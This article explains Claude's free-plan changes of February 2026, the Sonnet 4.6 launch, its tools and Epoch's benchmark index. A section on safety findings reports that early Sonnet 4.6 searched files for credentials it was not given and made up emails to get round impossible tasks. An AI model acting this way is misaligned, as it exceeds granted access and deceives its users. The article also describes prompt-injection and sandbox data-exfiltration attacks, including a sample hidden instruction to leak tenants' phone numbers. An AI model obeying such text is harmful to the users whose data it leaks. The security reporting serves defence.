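# Claude's free plan and the Sonnet 4.6 launch of February 2026

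## The free plan before and after February 2026

Claude is an AI assistant from Anthropic, an American company founded in 2021. People use it through a website or through phone and desktop apps, where they can type requests and attach documents or pictures. Anyone with an account can do this for free, while subscribers get more usage, more models and more tools. Its two largest rivals, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, also have free and paid versions.

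In February 2026 Anthropic improved Claude's free plan twice in six days. On 11 February it gave free users a group of tools previously included in its subscriptions, including one that makes spreadsheets, slides and documents. On 17 February it released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and made it the default for free users.

### Models, tokens and plans

Claude is the name of both the assistant and the language models that write its answers. In early 2026 Anthropic offered three lines of models. Haiku is the small one, fast and cheap, and Opus is the large one, for the hardest work. Sonnet is in the middle, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Default Model* (2026) calls it the everyday "workhorse" of the range. The number after the name marks the version, and Anthropic updates each line separately. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus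 4.5 in November, and these were still the newest versions in January 2026.

Users with a choice of models can pick one from a menu. Those who don't pick get the default model, so changing the default changes the model they use.

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic launches 1M-token context window on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. Developers who use Claude in their own programs through the API (application programming interface) pay for every token they send and a higher rate for every token they get back. On Anthropic's *Pricing* page in January 2026, a million tokens cost $1 for input and $5 for output with Haiku 4.5, $3 and $15 with Sonnet 4.5, and $5 and $25 with Opus 4.5. At those prices, sending a 10,000-token report and getting back a 1,000-token summary would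 have cost 1.5 cents with Haiku, 4.5 cents with Sonnet and 7.5 cents with Opus.

The context window is the most text that a model can take into account at once. Everything in a conversation counts towards it, including earlier messages and attached files. In late 2025, most subscribers had a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, according to Anthropic's help page *What is the maximum prompt length?*. For free users, Anthropic varied the size of the window with demand.

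People who use Claude's own apps pay a flat fee or nothing, rather than paying by the token, and have a usage limit that caps how much they can do in a given period. The table below shows the plans for individuals in January 2026. It draws on the pricing page and three Anthropic help pages, *Choosing a Claude plan*, *About Free Claude Usage* and *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*. It leaves out file creation, whose place in the plans changed over the winter.

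| Plan | Price | Usage | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | A limit that resets every five hours; the number of messages varies with demand | Chat, web search, analysis of text and images, code and charts, desktop extensions |
| Pro | $20 a month or $200 a year | At least five times Free per session at peak hours | Everything in Free, plus Claude Code, Research, unlimited projects, connectors, memory, extended thinking, more models, Claude in Excel |
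| Max | $100 or $200 a month | Five or twenty times Pro | Everything in Pro, plus higher output limits, early access to new features, priority at busy times |

Claude Code lets programmers give Claude tasks in their own code. The Research feature has Claude do a longer search and write up the results. Projects are workspaces for related chats and documents, and memory lets Claude draw on earlier conversations in a new one. With extended thinking, a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Organisations could buy separate Team and Enterprise plans.

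### Which model answered free users in January

Reports disagree on whether a free user in January 2026 was normally talking to Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. The confusion goes back to 15 October 2025, when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* describes the model as available "to all users", and its product page, *Claude 4.5 Haiku*, adds that anyone can chat with it on the web and on phones. These statements about availability don't establish that Haiku was the default. The product page also recommends the model to developers for the free tiers of their own products, which a hurried reader could mistake for a description of Claude's free plan.

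TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude Haiku 4.5 isn’t flashy* reported that Haiku 4.5 was now the default for all free users. A short item from The Verge, *Anthropic launches a new small model called Haiku 4.5*, which survives on the mirror site thevergetoday.pages.dev, reported only that free plans now had the model. An update added, "Free Claude plans do not default to Haiku 4.5."

The Verge's update deserves more weight than TechRadar's line because it was added to address this point and fits what came later. When free users got file creation in February, the feature ran on Sonnet 4.5, so they certainly had some access to that model. ScreenApp's *Claude AI Pricing Guide January 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog post and not a strong authority, lists both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 under the free plan at the end of January. TechRepublic described Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement for the previous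 Sonnet on both free and paid plans. Free users could most likely use both models, with Sonnet 4.5 as the default. Anthropic's October statements confirm that the free plan included Haiku 4.5 but don't establish which model was the default.

The size of the February change depends on which model was the default before it. If the default had been Haiku, free users would have moved from the small line to the middle one, whose tokens cost developers three times as much. Because it was Sonnet 4.5, they moved up one version within the same line, and the API price stayed the same.

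### Tools that came with a subscription

Anthropic launched file creation on 9 September 2025 as a preview for its Max, Team and Enterprise plans. A user can ask for a household budget and download a working Excel file instead of copying figures out of a chat. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) promised the feature to Pro users within weeks. They got it on 29 September, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and Anthropic took it out of preview for paying customers on 21 October.

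Skills followed in October. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files that Claude loads when a task calls for it. It might contain a firm's rules for formatting reports, for example. Compaction, added on 24 November, automatically summarises the older part of a long conversation so that the user can continue after the context window would have filled up. The release note doesn't specify a plan, but Anthropic presumably limited compaction to subscribers until the following February, when it presented the feature as an addition to the free plan.

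A connector lets Claude read from or act in another service, such as Slack or Notion. In January, the pricing page listed connectors under the Pro plan, along with links to Google's email, calendar and documents. Free users had only desktop extensions, which are add-ons for the desktop app.

Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed file creation as free at least six days before Anthropic announced that it was. In the version of the page that followed the release of Opus 4.5 in November, the entry "Create files and execute code" appears under Pro but not under Free. In the January version, the same entry appears under Free. That version must be older than 5 February, when Opus 4.6 came out, because it still lists Opus 4.5 as the top model.

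Anthropic may have switched file creation on early for some free accounts, or it may have changed the page before the product. TechRadar's *Claude just made its most powerful tools free* weakly supports early access, mentioning in passing that free users could until then experiment with such features only "a little bit". Other press coverage treated file creation as new to free users on 11 February. Anthropic told free users that day that they had the feature, and it is the safest date for when all of them had it.

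### 11 February: the tools

The 11 February announcement covered file creation, connectors, skills and compaction. Free users could now have Claude make and edit Excel spreadsheets, PowerPoint presentations, Word documents and PDFs in a conversation. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Gets More Free Features as OpenAI Starts Showing Ads* (2026) reported that this used Sonnet 4.5, and that Pro subscribers had the more capable Opus.

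The connectors linked Claude to many services, including Asana, Zapier, Stripe, Canva, Figma and WordPress, according to MacRumors. Lovejoy, in *Claude’s free tier now connects to apps*, also listed Google's Workspace apps, which had been named as a Pro feature in January. Anthropic supplied ready-made skills for the four file types, and users could write their own.

Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier* mentions some smaller improvements released the same day, including interactive responses and better voice and image search. It also reports that Anthropic ended the announcement with the line "No ads in sight". Two days earlier, OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT among some American users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

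Anthropic did not announce more usage for free users. MacRumors noted that the cap on free use did not appear to have risen, and Business Today (2026) likewise wrote that longer conversations were not unlimited. Compaction eases the limit on conversation length, but not the limit on usage. A free user revising an essay with Claude no longer had to open a new chat and explain everything again when the conversation grew too long for the context window, but still had to stop when the five-hour allowance ran out.

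Anthropic warns in its help page *Create and edit files with Claude* that creating files uses more of the allowance than ordinary chat, so free users who create files could reach their limit sooner. From 11 February, free users could do new kinds of work, but Anthropic had not promised that they could do more work overall.

Extended thinking also became part of the free plan at about this time, with less notice from the press. In January it had been a reason to buy Pro. Anthropic's home page lists it under Free in a version whose contents date it to between 11 February and 2 March, but the exact day of the change is uncertain. For someone with a hard question in mathematics or law, the change may have mattered as much as the tools did, because extended thinking affects how the model arrives at an answer and not just the answer's format.

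### 17 February: the model

Six days later Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6. The larger model, Opus 4.6, had come out twelve days before Sonnet, on 5 February. Anthropic made Sonnet 4.6 the default for both Free and Pro users and kept the API price at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Pro subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could also switch to Opus 4.6 and had higher usage limits.

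Near the end of the announcement, which is mostly about the model, Anthropic wrote that it had moved the free tier to Sonnet 4.6 by default and added, "it now includes file creation, connectors, skills, and compaction." The sentence is accurate, since free users had all of those features on 17 February. But "now" suggests that the features arrived that day, and "it" can refer to the free tier or to the model.

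Two days later, Pattanaik (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.6 with expanded coding*, reported that the free tier had a new default model "which includes features such as file creation". This implies that the tools were part of Sonnet 4.6 and arrived with it. They had already been running on the free plan with Sonnet 4.5 for six days, and subscribers had used file creation since the previous September, before Sonnet 4.5 was released.

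Anthropic's release notes do little to correct this impression. They have entries for 5, 12, 13 and 17 February but none for the 11th, and the entry for the 17th describes Sonnet 4.6 without mentioning the free plan. A reader relying on them would learn about the model but not about the opening of the tools.

A review of free file creation dated 12 February is a review of Sonnet 4.5's work, because Anthropic had not yet released Sonnet 4.6. For the same reason, a rise in sign-ups between the two dates could be partly due to the tools or the argument over advertising, but not to Sonnet 4.6.

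### In the announcement but outside the free plan

Anthropic's post of 17 February addressed several audiences, and much of it did not concern free users. The easiest part to misread is about Cowork, a mode of the desktop app in which Claude carries out longer office tasks with the files on a user's computer. Anthropic wrote that for those "on our Free and Pro plans" Sonnet 4.6 was now the default "in claude.ai and Claude Cowork", which naturally reads as though both plans included both products.

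Free users did not get Cowork with the Sonnet 4.6 launch. Anthropic had opened Cowork to Max subscribers on 12 January and to Pro subscribers on 16 January, only on Macs, and its home page from the weeks around the launch still listed Cowork under Pro. The sentence in the post combines two changes. Sonnet 4.6 became the default in ordinary chat for Free and Pro users, and in Cowork for Pro users.

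Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.6 a context window of one million tokens "in beta", five times what most subscribers had in late 2025. There is no sign that this window ever reached free chats, and a good deal of evidence that it did not. When Anthropic first offered a window of this size, for Sonnet 4 in August 2025, it restricted the beta to API customers in a high usage tier or with special limits. At the end of that year Anthropic still offered it only through the API, and even Enterprise customers had only 500,000 tokens in chat.

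The one-million-token context window left beta in March 2026. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announces the change for the Claude Platform, the company's service for developers. For chats on paid plans, however, a help page that Anthropic published late in 2026 lists a 500,000-token window for Sonnet 4.6, half the size given in the launch post.

If subscribers had half a million tokens with this model, free users are very unlikely to have had a million. Anthropic did not commit to a number for them. Its *How large is Claude’s context window?* says the free window varies with demand. Tom's Guide's *Claude just made two of its best features free*, from March 2026, puts it at 200,000 tokens. That is about 500 pages, more than most people will ever paste into a chat, but a fifth of the million tokens in the headlines.

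Computer use, the ability to operate a screen by clicking and typing, caused a similar misunderstanding. Anthropic's announcement discussed it at length, and TechRepublic concluded that executing "multi-step computer tasks" had become feasible without a subscription. Sonnet 4.6 could do this, but the free plan included no product that used the ability. Claude in Chrome, an extension through which Claude navigates websites, was for subscribers. On 23 March, Anthropic let Claude operate a user's own desktop, in a trial for Pro and Max.

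It was clearer who the remaining features in the post were for. Connectors inside the Excel add-in were available on Pro plans and above, and the changes to web search and code execution were for developers using the API. The developer features also included compaction, in beta. It shares its name with the feature that free users had received on 11 February, but developers had to build it into their own programs.

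Opus also remained limited to paid plans. Anthropic advertised Sonnet 4.6 as close to Opus in ability, but in the same post it called Opus 4.6 "the strongest option for tasks that demand the deepest reasoning", such as restructuring a large body of code. Free users could not try such a task on Opus to compare the two models.

Claude Code, the source of much of Anthropic's evidence for the new model, was also for subscribers only. Anthropic reported, for example, that programmers who tested Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code preferred it to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time. Free users could ask the same model for code in a chat window, but could not set it to work on a whole project as those testers had.

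Research, unlimited projects and the Excel and Chrome add-ons were also limited to paying users, as was memory until 2 March. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the default model on Free and Pro on 30 June. Claude Code was still missing from the free column of Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* at the end of November 2026.

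## Technical documents and security tests: what the new tools do

File creation is the most important of the four tools that free users received on 11 February, because skills and compaction stop working if a user turns it off. Connectors still work, but they often supply the material that goes into a file.

### File creation

Because a language model produces text and can't type out an Excel workbook directly, Claude writes a program to build one, in a language such as Python or JavaScript. It runs the program on a temporary computer and gives the user the finished file to download or save to Google Drive. The user sees a summary of what Claude is doing and can inspect the steps.

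The temporary computer is a sandbox, so programs running on it are cut off from the user's own machine and other people's work. Anthropic gives each user a separate sandbox and limits its storage, internet access and the time a task can take. Each uploaded or finished file can be up to 30 megabytes, far more than most household or office documents need.

Code also makes the arithmetic more dependable, because a program gets the same total every time, whereas a model adding up 300 expenses one token at a time can make a mistake. The workbook can contain working formulas, so the totals change when the user corrects an entry. Claude can still write the wrong program, and the workbook will look just as tidy if a formula adds up the wrong column.

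If a job needs software packages that the sandbox does not have, the sandbox can download them by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans. They come from approved sources, including PyPI and npm, the main public libraries of Python and JavaScript code. A user who switches off this network access can still make ordinary documents with the packages already installed.

### Connectors

Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for linking AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains how they work. A service such as Notion has an MCP server, a program that gives Claude tools for tasks such as searching notes or creating a page. To use the service, Claude picks a tool and sends a request. The server carries it out and returns the result, which Claude reads along with the rest of the conversation.

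The user has to sign in first. Most connectors use OAuth, the system behind buttons like "Sign in with Google". The user logs in with the service itself and approves a list of permissions, so Claude never receives the password. The user can withdraw the permission later in Claude's settings or the service's.

Through a connector, Claude has the same access as the user. Anthropic explains that if someone can't open a Google Drive folder, Claude can't open it through that person's connector either. This protects colleagues' files from the user, but it does little to protect the user's own files, because Claude can reach everything the user has permission to see and has let the connector use.

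Some tools can only read data, while others can send a message, change a record or delete a page, and mistakes with these can be hard to undo. In a May 2026 FAQ, Anthropic described most of the connectors for Google, Microsoft and Slack as read-only. In July it let the Microsoft 365 connector send email and edit files if an organisation's administrators agreed. The FAQ is less reliable on who has connectors than on how they work, because it still listed them as unavailable to free users three months after those users got them.

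Claude asks the user to approve a tool before using it. The user can approve a single use or choose "Allow always", which Anthropic recommends only for tools the user would trust to run unsupervised. Repeated requests can tempt users to choose it for other tools too.

### Skills

The main file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md, begins with the skill's name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. Any reference documents, templates and small programs are in separate files.

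Claude reads the folder in stages, as Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes. At the start of a conversation, it sees only each skill's name and description. If a skill fits the request, Claude opens the full SKILL.md, and it opens other files only if the instructions point to them and the task calls for them. For example, Anthropic's PDF skill keeps its advice on filling in forms in a separate file, which Claude can skip when the user only wants to join two PDFs.

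This saves space in the context window. Anthropic estimates in its developer documentation that a skill's name and description take about 100 tokens, and its main instructions fewer than 5,000. Twenty skills would use about 2,000 tokens before any are used, or 1% of a 200,000-token window. If Claude read all twenty sets of instructions at the start, they could fill up to half of the window.

Programs in the folder reduce what Claude has to read even further. The PDF skill includes one that lists the blank fields in a form. Claude can run it without loading the program or the PDF into the conversation, and sees only the resulting list.

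Claude uses Anthropic's ready-made skills automatically when a request needs them, and users can upload their own as ZIP files, according to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*. Claude decides from a skill's description whether to open the rest of the skill, so it may not use a good skill if the description is vague.

### Compaction

When a conversation nears the context window's limit and compaction begins, the user may see a notice that Claude is "organizing its thoughts". The old messages stay in the chat, and Anthropic says Claude can still refer to them. A first message that alone exceeds the window can still cause an error, because there are no earlier messages to summarise.

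Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the developers' version in more detail. The process starts when the input passes 150,000 tokens, unless the developer sets another threshold of at least 50,000. The model then writes a summary, and the API drops everything before it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, gives the model's standard input limit as 200,000 tokens, so by default compaction begins at three-quarters of the limit. The Claude app may use a different threshold, especially on the free plan, where the context window varies with demand.

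A summary leaves out parts of the conversation. Under the standard instructions, developers' models include whatever would help to continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The result should be more likely to preserve the general plan than an exception the user mentioned two hours earlier. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* acknowledges that the default summary can drop something needed later, and says developers can write their own instructions for the summary or keep the latest messages word for word. App users can repeat important details. Claude's access to the old messages may also help, but only if Claude recognises that something is missing and looks for it.

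Anthropic's help pages differ on who has compaction. According to the page on usage and length limits, it is available to anyone with code execution turned on. *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* mentions only paying users, but that page is about paid plans, so its wording doesn't exclude free users. Anthropic named compaction as part of the free plan in both of its February announcements.

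### From scattered notes to a spreadsheet

Suppose the secretary of a tenants' association keeps repair notes in Notion, with one hurried page for each visit to a building. The secretary has a free Claude account and wants a spreadsheet of open repairs that lists the building, date, contractor and expected cost for each.

The first step is to connect Notion, one of the services that Engadget listed as open to free users in February. If the notes were in a service outside Anthropic's directory, the secretary could add it as a custom connector, but a free account can have only one. The service would also have to be reachable over the public internet, which rules out a private office server, because the connection comes from Anthropic's computers even when the user is working in the desktop app.

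Claude then searches Notion and reads the pages it finds. Each result is limited to 25,000 tokens, or nearly 19,000 words, so reading a few years of notes would take several requests. Each result also takes up room in the context window.

To make the spreadsheet, Claude opens Anthropic's Excel skill and any skill the secretary has uploaded with the association's preferred columns and colours. It then writes and runs code to create the workbook, and returns the file. A very large job could exceed the sandbox's time limit, and the secretary would have to split it up.

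Over the rest of the afternoon, the secretary asks for a separate sheet for each building, explains that two spellings of a contractor's name refer to the same firm, and tells Claude to leave out a boiler that the landlord has already paid for. The conversation grows until compaction begins. If the summary omits the boiler instruction, the boiler may reappear in the next version of the spreadsheet, and only someone who checks the rows will notice. Recording such decisions on a sheet in the workbook would be safer than relying on the summary, because the file remains available for the whole conversation.

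The usage limit is the most likely obstacle for the secretary, because long conversations, connectors and file creation all use more of the allowance than ordinary chat. Putting the finished list back into Notion could also fail, because it requires a connector that can write to Notion, the secretary's approval, and permission to edit the page.

### How hidden instructions reach Claude

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone hides in material that the model will read. In the secretary's case, the notes might include an email from a stranger, with a line in tiny white text telling any AI assistant to send the tenants' phone numbers to a certain address. Claude receives the secretary's request and the notes as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach a model to ignore instructions in the notes, but it can't guarantee that the model always will.

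The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on what the model can reach. It might make a model that can only chat give a silly or misleading answer, but if the model can read private files and also send data out or change records, it could leak or destroy data. Free users could already come across hidden instructions through web search. From 11 February, the same conversation could also include their Slack messages and a sandbox with access to parts of the internet.

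Skills add a more direct route, because a user who installs one from a stranger gives Claude that stranger's instructions and possibly code to run. Anthropic names prompt injection and data theft as the main risks and advises users to read everything in a skill from a less trusted source before turning it on. Few free users could review a folder of Python code with much confidence.

### Attack tests on Sonnet 4.6

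Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with Sonnet 4.6, provides the main evidence on how well the new model resists such attacks. It covers four kinds of test. In the coding and computer use tests, a program from the security company Gray Swan attacked the model, refining its attack over up to 200 attempts. An attack succeeded if any attempt reached its goal. In the browser test, an attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios to plant instructions in a web page.

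Anthropic ran these three tests on the model alone and again with extra protections around it, called safeguards. For file creation, these include a separate detector meant to spot injected instructions and stop the task. The table gives the share of goals or scenarios in which an attack succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them.

| Test | Thinking | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
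|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, up to 200 attempts | Standard | 87.5%, then 25.0% | 7.5%, then 5.0% | 0%, then 0% |
| Coding, up to 200 attempts | Extended | 70.0%, then 25.0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| Computer use, up to 200 attempts | Standard | 92.9%, then 71.4% | 64.3%, then 50.0% | 85.7%, then 64.3% |
| Computer use, up to 200 attempts | Extended | 92.9%, then 85.7% | 42.9%, then 50.0% | 78.6%, then 57.1% |
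| Browser, up to 10 attempts | Standard | 49.4%, then 2.1% | 1.3%, then 0.5% | 2.8%, then 0.8% |
| Browser, up to 10 attempts | Extended | 54.2% (no result with safeguards) | 1.3% (no result with safeguards) | 2.1% (no result with safeguards) |

Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 in every row. The browser result is the most striking. Without safeguards, attacks worked in 192 of the 389 scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 with standard thinking and in five against Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's claim in the launch post of a "major improvement" is justified.

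The post also describes Sonnet 4.6 as equal to Opus 4.6, which is roughly right. Sonnet did better in the computer-use test and slightly worse in coding with standard thinking. With safeguards, Sonnet failed two browser scenarios and Opus failed three, which are too few failures to rank them.

In computer use with extended thinking, the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.6 was higher with safeguards (50%) than without them (42.9%). All the 200-attempt figures for computer use are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 goals. If so, the difference is between six goals and seven and could easily be chance.

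Giving an attacker 200 attempts at one target is also a harsh test. With safeguards and standard thinking, single attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 0.04% of the time in coding and 8.6% of the time in computer use. However, an attacker who plants the same text where thousands of people's assistants will read it gets thousands of single attempts, so even a low success rate can produce victims.

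The free plan included neither computer use, where the results were worst, nor the browser extension. The coding test is closer to file creation, since Claude runs code in both. The fourth test, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, is the best match for connectors. In it, Gray Swan hid instructions in tool results across 19 scenarios. Anthropic presents the benchmark results in a chart and describes Sonnet 4.6 as significantly better than Sonnet 4.5 and comparable to Opus 4.6. None of the four tests covers the free plan's combination of tools.

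From 11 to 17 February, free users had the new tools with Sonnet 4.5, which failed on a quarter of the goals in the coding test even with safeguards. The switch to Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February therefore probably improved the tools' safety more than their usefulness, though no test compared the two. Its successor, Sonnet 5, resisted prompt injection even better, according to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5.

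### A leak through the code sandbox

In autumn 2025, before free users had file creation, security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed that the feature could leak private data. He hid instructions in material that Claude would read. Claude then collected some of the user's data in its sandbox and sent it to an account that Rehberger controlled. The sandbox blocked most of the internet but could still reach Anthropic's developer service, where anyone can have an account. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that the attack depended on network access, which was on by default for some plans.

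TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Rehberger told Anthropic about the problem, and that the company at first classed it as a "model safety issue", not a security vulnerability. This put it outside Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* reports that Anthropic accepted on 30 October that such leaks belonged in the programme.

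The leak was first classified as the model's mistake. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger argued that the sandbox's default network settings were at fault, and that the sandbox should only be able to contact the user's own account. This restriction would be a stronger protection than better training, because the sandbox couldn't send data to the attacker even if the model obeyed the attacker's instructions.

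Eleven weeks later, the same method still worked on another Anthropic product. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, described how the security firm PromptArmor got Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's developer service. The demonstration suggests that Anthropic was slow to fix a known problem everywhere it occurred. Cowork was for subscribers, however, and the demonstration doesn't establish that the free plan's sandbox had the same weakness when it opened a month later.

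Anthropic warned users about this kind of leak before Rehberger's report and still does. It advises them to watch Claude at work and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, objected to similar advice for Cowork. Willison wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that it was not fair to expect "regular non-programmer users" to spot the signs of an attack. The objection applies at least as well to free users, many of whom will be trying such tools for the first time.

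### Other safety findings

A model with access to someone's accounts can also overstep when no attacker is involved. A monitoring system recorded some cases while Anthropic staff were trying out early versions of Sonnet 4.6. When asked to fetch Slack messages, for example, the model searched the computer's files for login credentials that nobody had given it. In tests of computer use, it got round impossible tasks by making up emails or creating missing material, and did so more often than Opus 4.6. Clear instructions reduced this behaviour more in Sonnet than in Opus.

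In coding tests without a screen to click on, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 checked its work more thoroughly than Sonnet 4.5 and was better at avoiding destructive actions. In one test, it refused all 150 requests for malicious code, while Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7%. In a separate test with Claude Code's tools and standard protections, it refused 99.4% of malicious requests, up from 95.1%, but helped with 91.8% of legitimate ones, down from 98.2%. Much of that drop was in requests to find weaknesses in software, which security professionals make for good reasons.

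Overall, Anthropic judged Sonnet 4.6 to be about as well aligned as Opus 4.6, meaning it behaved as its developers intended to a similar degree. The company found no sign of systematic deception or deliberate sabotage. An automated comparison also rated Sonnet 4.6 safer than the rival models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself and called it lightweight.

Anthropic's reviewers also found a problem in ordinary chat. In long conversations with a user in a mental health crisis, Sonnet 4.6 sometimes mentioned a helpline late or not at all, and sometimes offered itself as an alternative to one. Automated scores had shown an improvement despite this. Anthropic then added instructions to the Claude app telling the model to offer such help without delay, and found that the unwanted behaviour fell to about the level of Sonnet 4.5. With these instructions, the new model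 probably handled such conversations no worse for free users than the old one.

Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, the same protections against serious misuse that it had applied to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It reasoned that Sonnet 4.6 was generally less capable than Opus 4.6 and so could not add much danger. The system card slightly overstates this when it puts Sonnet 4.6 below earlier models in every test related to biological weapons. On a set of unusual biology questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 59%, higher than Opus 4.5 at 52% and just below Opus 4.6 at 60%. Anthropic considers that test a weak signal, and the result is still consistent with Sonnet 4.6 being less capable than Opus 4.6.

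For the same reason, Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 less thoroughly than Opus 4.6. It left out some of the methods it had used on the larger model, and no outside group studied Sonnet 4.6's alignment in depth. Anthropic wanted to save that effort for models that advance the state of the art. This makes sense for the most extreme risks, which grow with a model's ability, but less sense for everyday failures like the missing helpline. Those failures matter more as more people use a model, and Sonnet 4.6 was about to become the default for everyone on the free plan.

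### Protections and privacy on a free account

Free users have the same basic protections as subscribers. Each has a separate sandbox, the detector for injected instructions applies to everyone, and users can turn off file creation or disconnect a service whenever they like. On the Free, Pro and Max plans, Anthropic also blocks public sharing of conversations that contain files made with the tool. Organisations have further controls, as of late 2026:

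| Protection | Free | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access for the sandbox | On by default; the user can turn it off | Owner decides; Anthropic's help page gives both on and off as the default | Off by default; owner decides |
| Choosing which extra websites the sandbox can reach | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping a connector from making changes | The user can turn off tools or approve each use | Owner can block changes for everyone | Owner can block changes for everyone or by role |
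| Automatic scanning of skills | No | No | Optional, in beta |

Anthropic added the newest of these, skill scanning, on 6 August 2026, almost six months after skills came to the free plan. When someone uploads or edits a skill from outside Anthropic, the scan checks it for malicious content, usually within two minutes, and blocks it if it finds a problem. Free users have to check skills themselves.

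The default for internet access is harder to justify. Anthropic recommends that cautious organisations start with access off and widen it as they gain confidence. On the free plan, access is on by default for people who have no security department and may never open the settings. Turning it off blocks the route that Rehberger used, but connectors can still exchange data with their own services.

Anthropic may also use free users' chats to train its models if they leave the "model improvement" setting on. The same applies to Pro and Max, so a $20 subscription doesn't buy more privacy here. With the setting on, Anthropic can keep chats for up to five years. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.6 partly on data from users who had agreed to this, according to the model's system card.

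According to Anthropic's privacy pages, training data can include whole conversations, along with anything a user copies into the chat from a connected service, but not the raw material that a connector fetches. The secretary's Notion pages would therefore stay out of the training data, though a paragraph pasted from one of them could be included. It is less clear what happens to details from the notes that Claude repeats in its answers.

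When the setting is off, Anthropic can still use conversations that its systems flag for a safety review to improve its detection of misuse. It can also use chats that people submit as feedback with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Anthropic doesn't train Claude on incognito chats, even when the setting is on.

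## Benchmarks and preference tests: how close Sonnet 4.6 came to the best models

Sonnet 4.6 was close behind the best public models of February 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability, it was about four points behind the leader, and Google had released a model with the same score three months earlier. In one test of office work it did as well as the larger Opus 4.6, but it was weaker in factual recall, mathematics and command-line work.

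Most of these results come from tests run through the API, often with the model reasoning at length before each answer. Free users had the same model but did not necessarily use it under those conditions.

### Two measures: the gap and the lag

AI companies use "frontier" loosely, so the claim that free users got frontier-level AI is hard to check. Two measurements make it easier. The gap is the difference between a model's score and the best score of any public model on the same day. The lag is the time since a public model first reached that model's score.

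The gap and the lag can change separately. A rival's breakthrough can immediately widen the gap without adding to the lag. If no new models come out for a month, the gap stays the same but the lag grows by thirty days. Gaps on different indexes also can't be compared, because each index has its own scale, while lags are always measured in days.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, builds the ECI from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. A plain average of the scores would be misleading, because few models have taken all the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. A model that scores 40% on hard tests may be more capable than one that scores 80% on easy tests.

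Epoch therefore fits all the results together. Each AI model gets one number for its ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises as ability increases. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 153 should score about 65%, and a model with 157 about 80%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, both would score at least 99%, so the result would hardly distinguish them.

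Epoch works out how difficult each test is from the results of models that have taken several of the same tests. A model can therefore have an ECI score without taking every test, although Epoch requires at least four.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a model that scores 153 isn't 2% better than one that scores 150.

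Epoch compares the index with work by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to show what a few points are worth. METR estimates the task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of that length. In Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, the model is five points above Sonnet 4.5, and METR's figures for the two, 3 hours 44 minutes and 2 hours 2 minutes, nearly fit that pattern. By the same rule, a four-point gap would mean tasks about 1.7 times as long.

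The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on famous tests, which makes it look more capable than it is. They can also choose which results to publish. Epoch reduces the second problem by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds new data, even for models that haven't changed. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier snapshot of the index, but two points behind on Epoch's model pages in late 2026. A comparison this close should use scores from a single version of the index, and even then the gap is approximate.

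### The gap and the lag in February 2026

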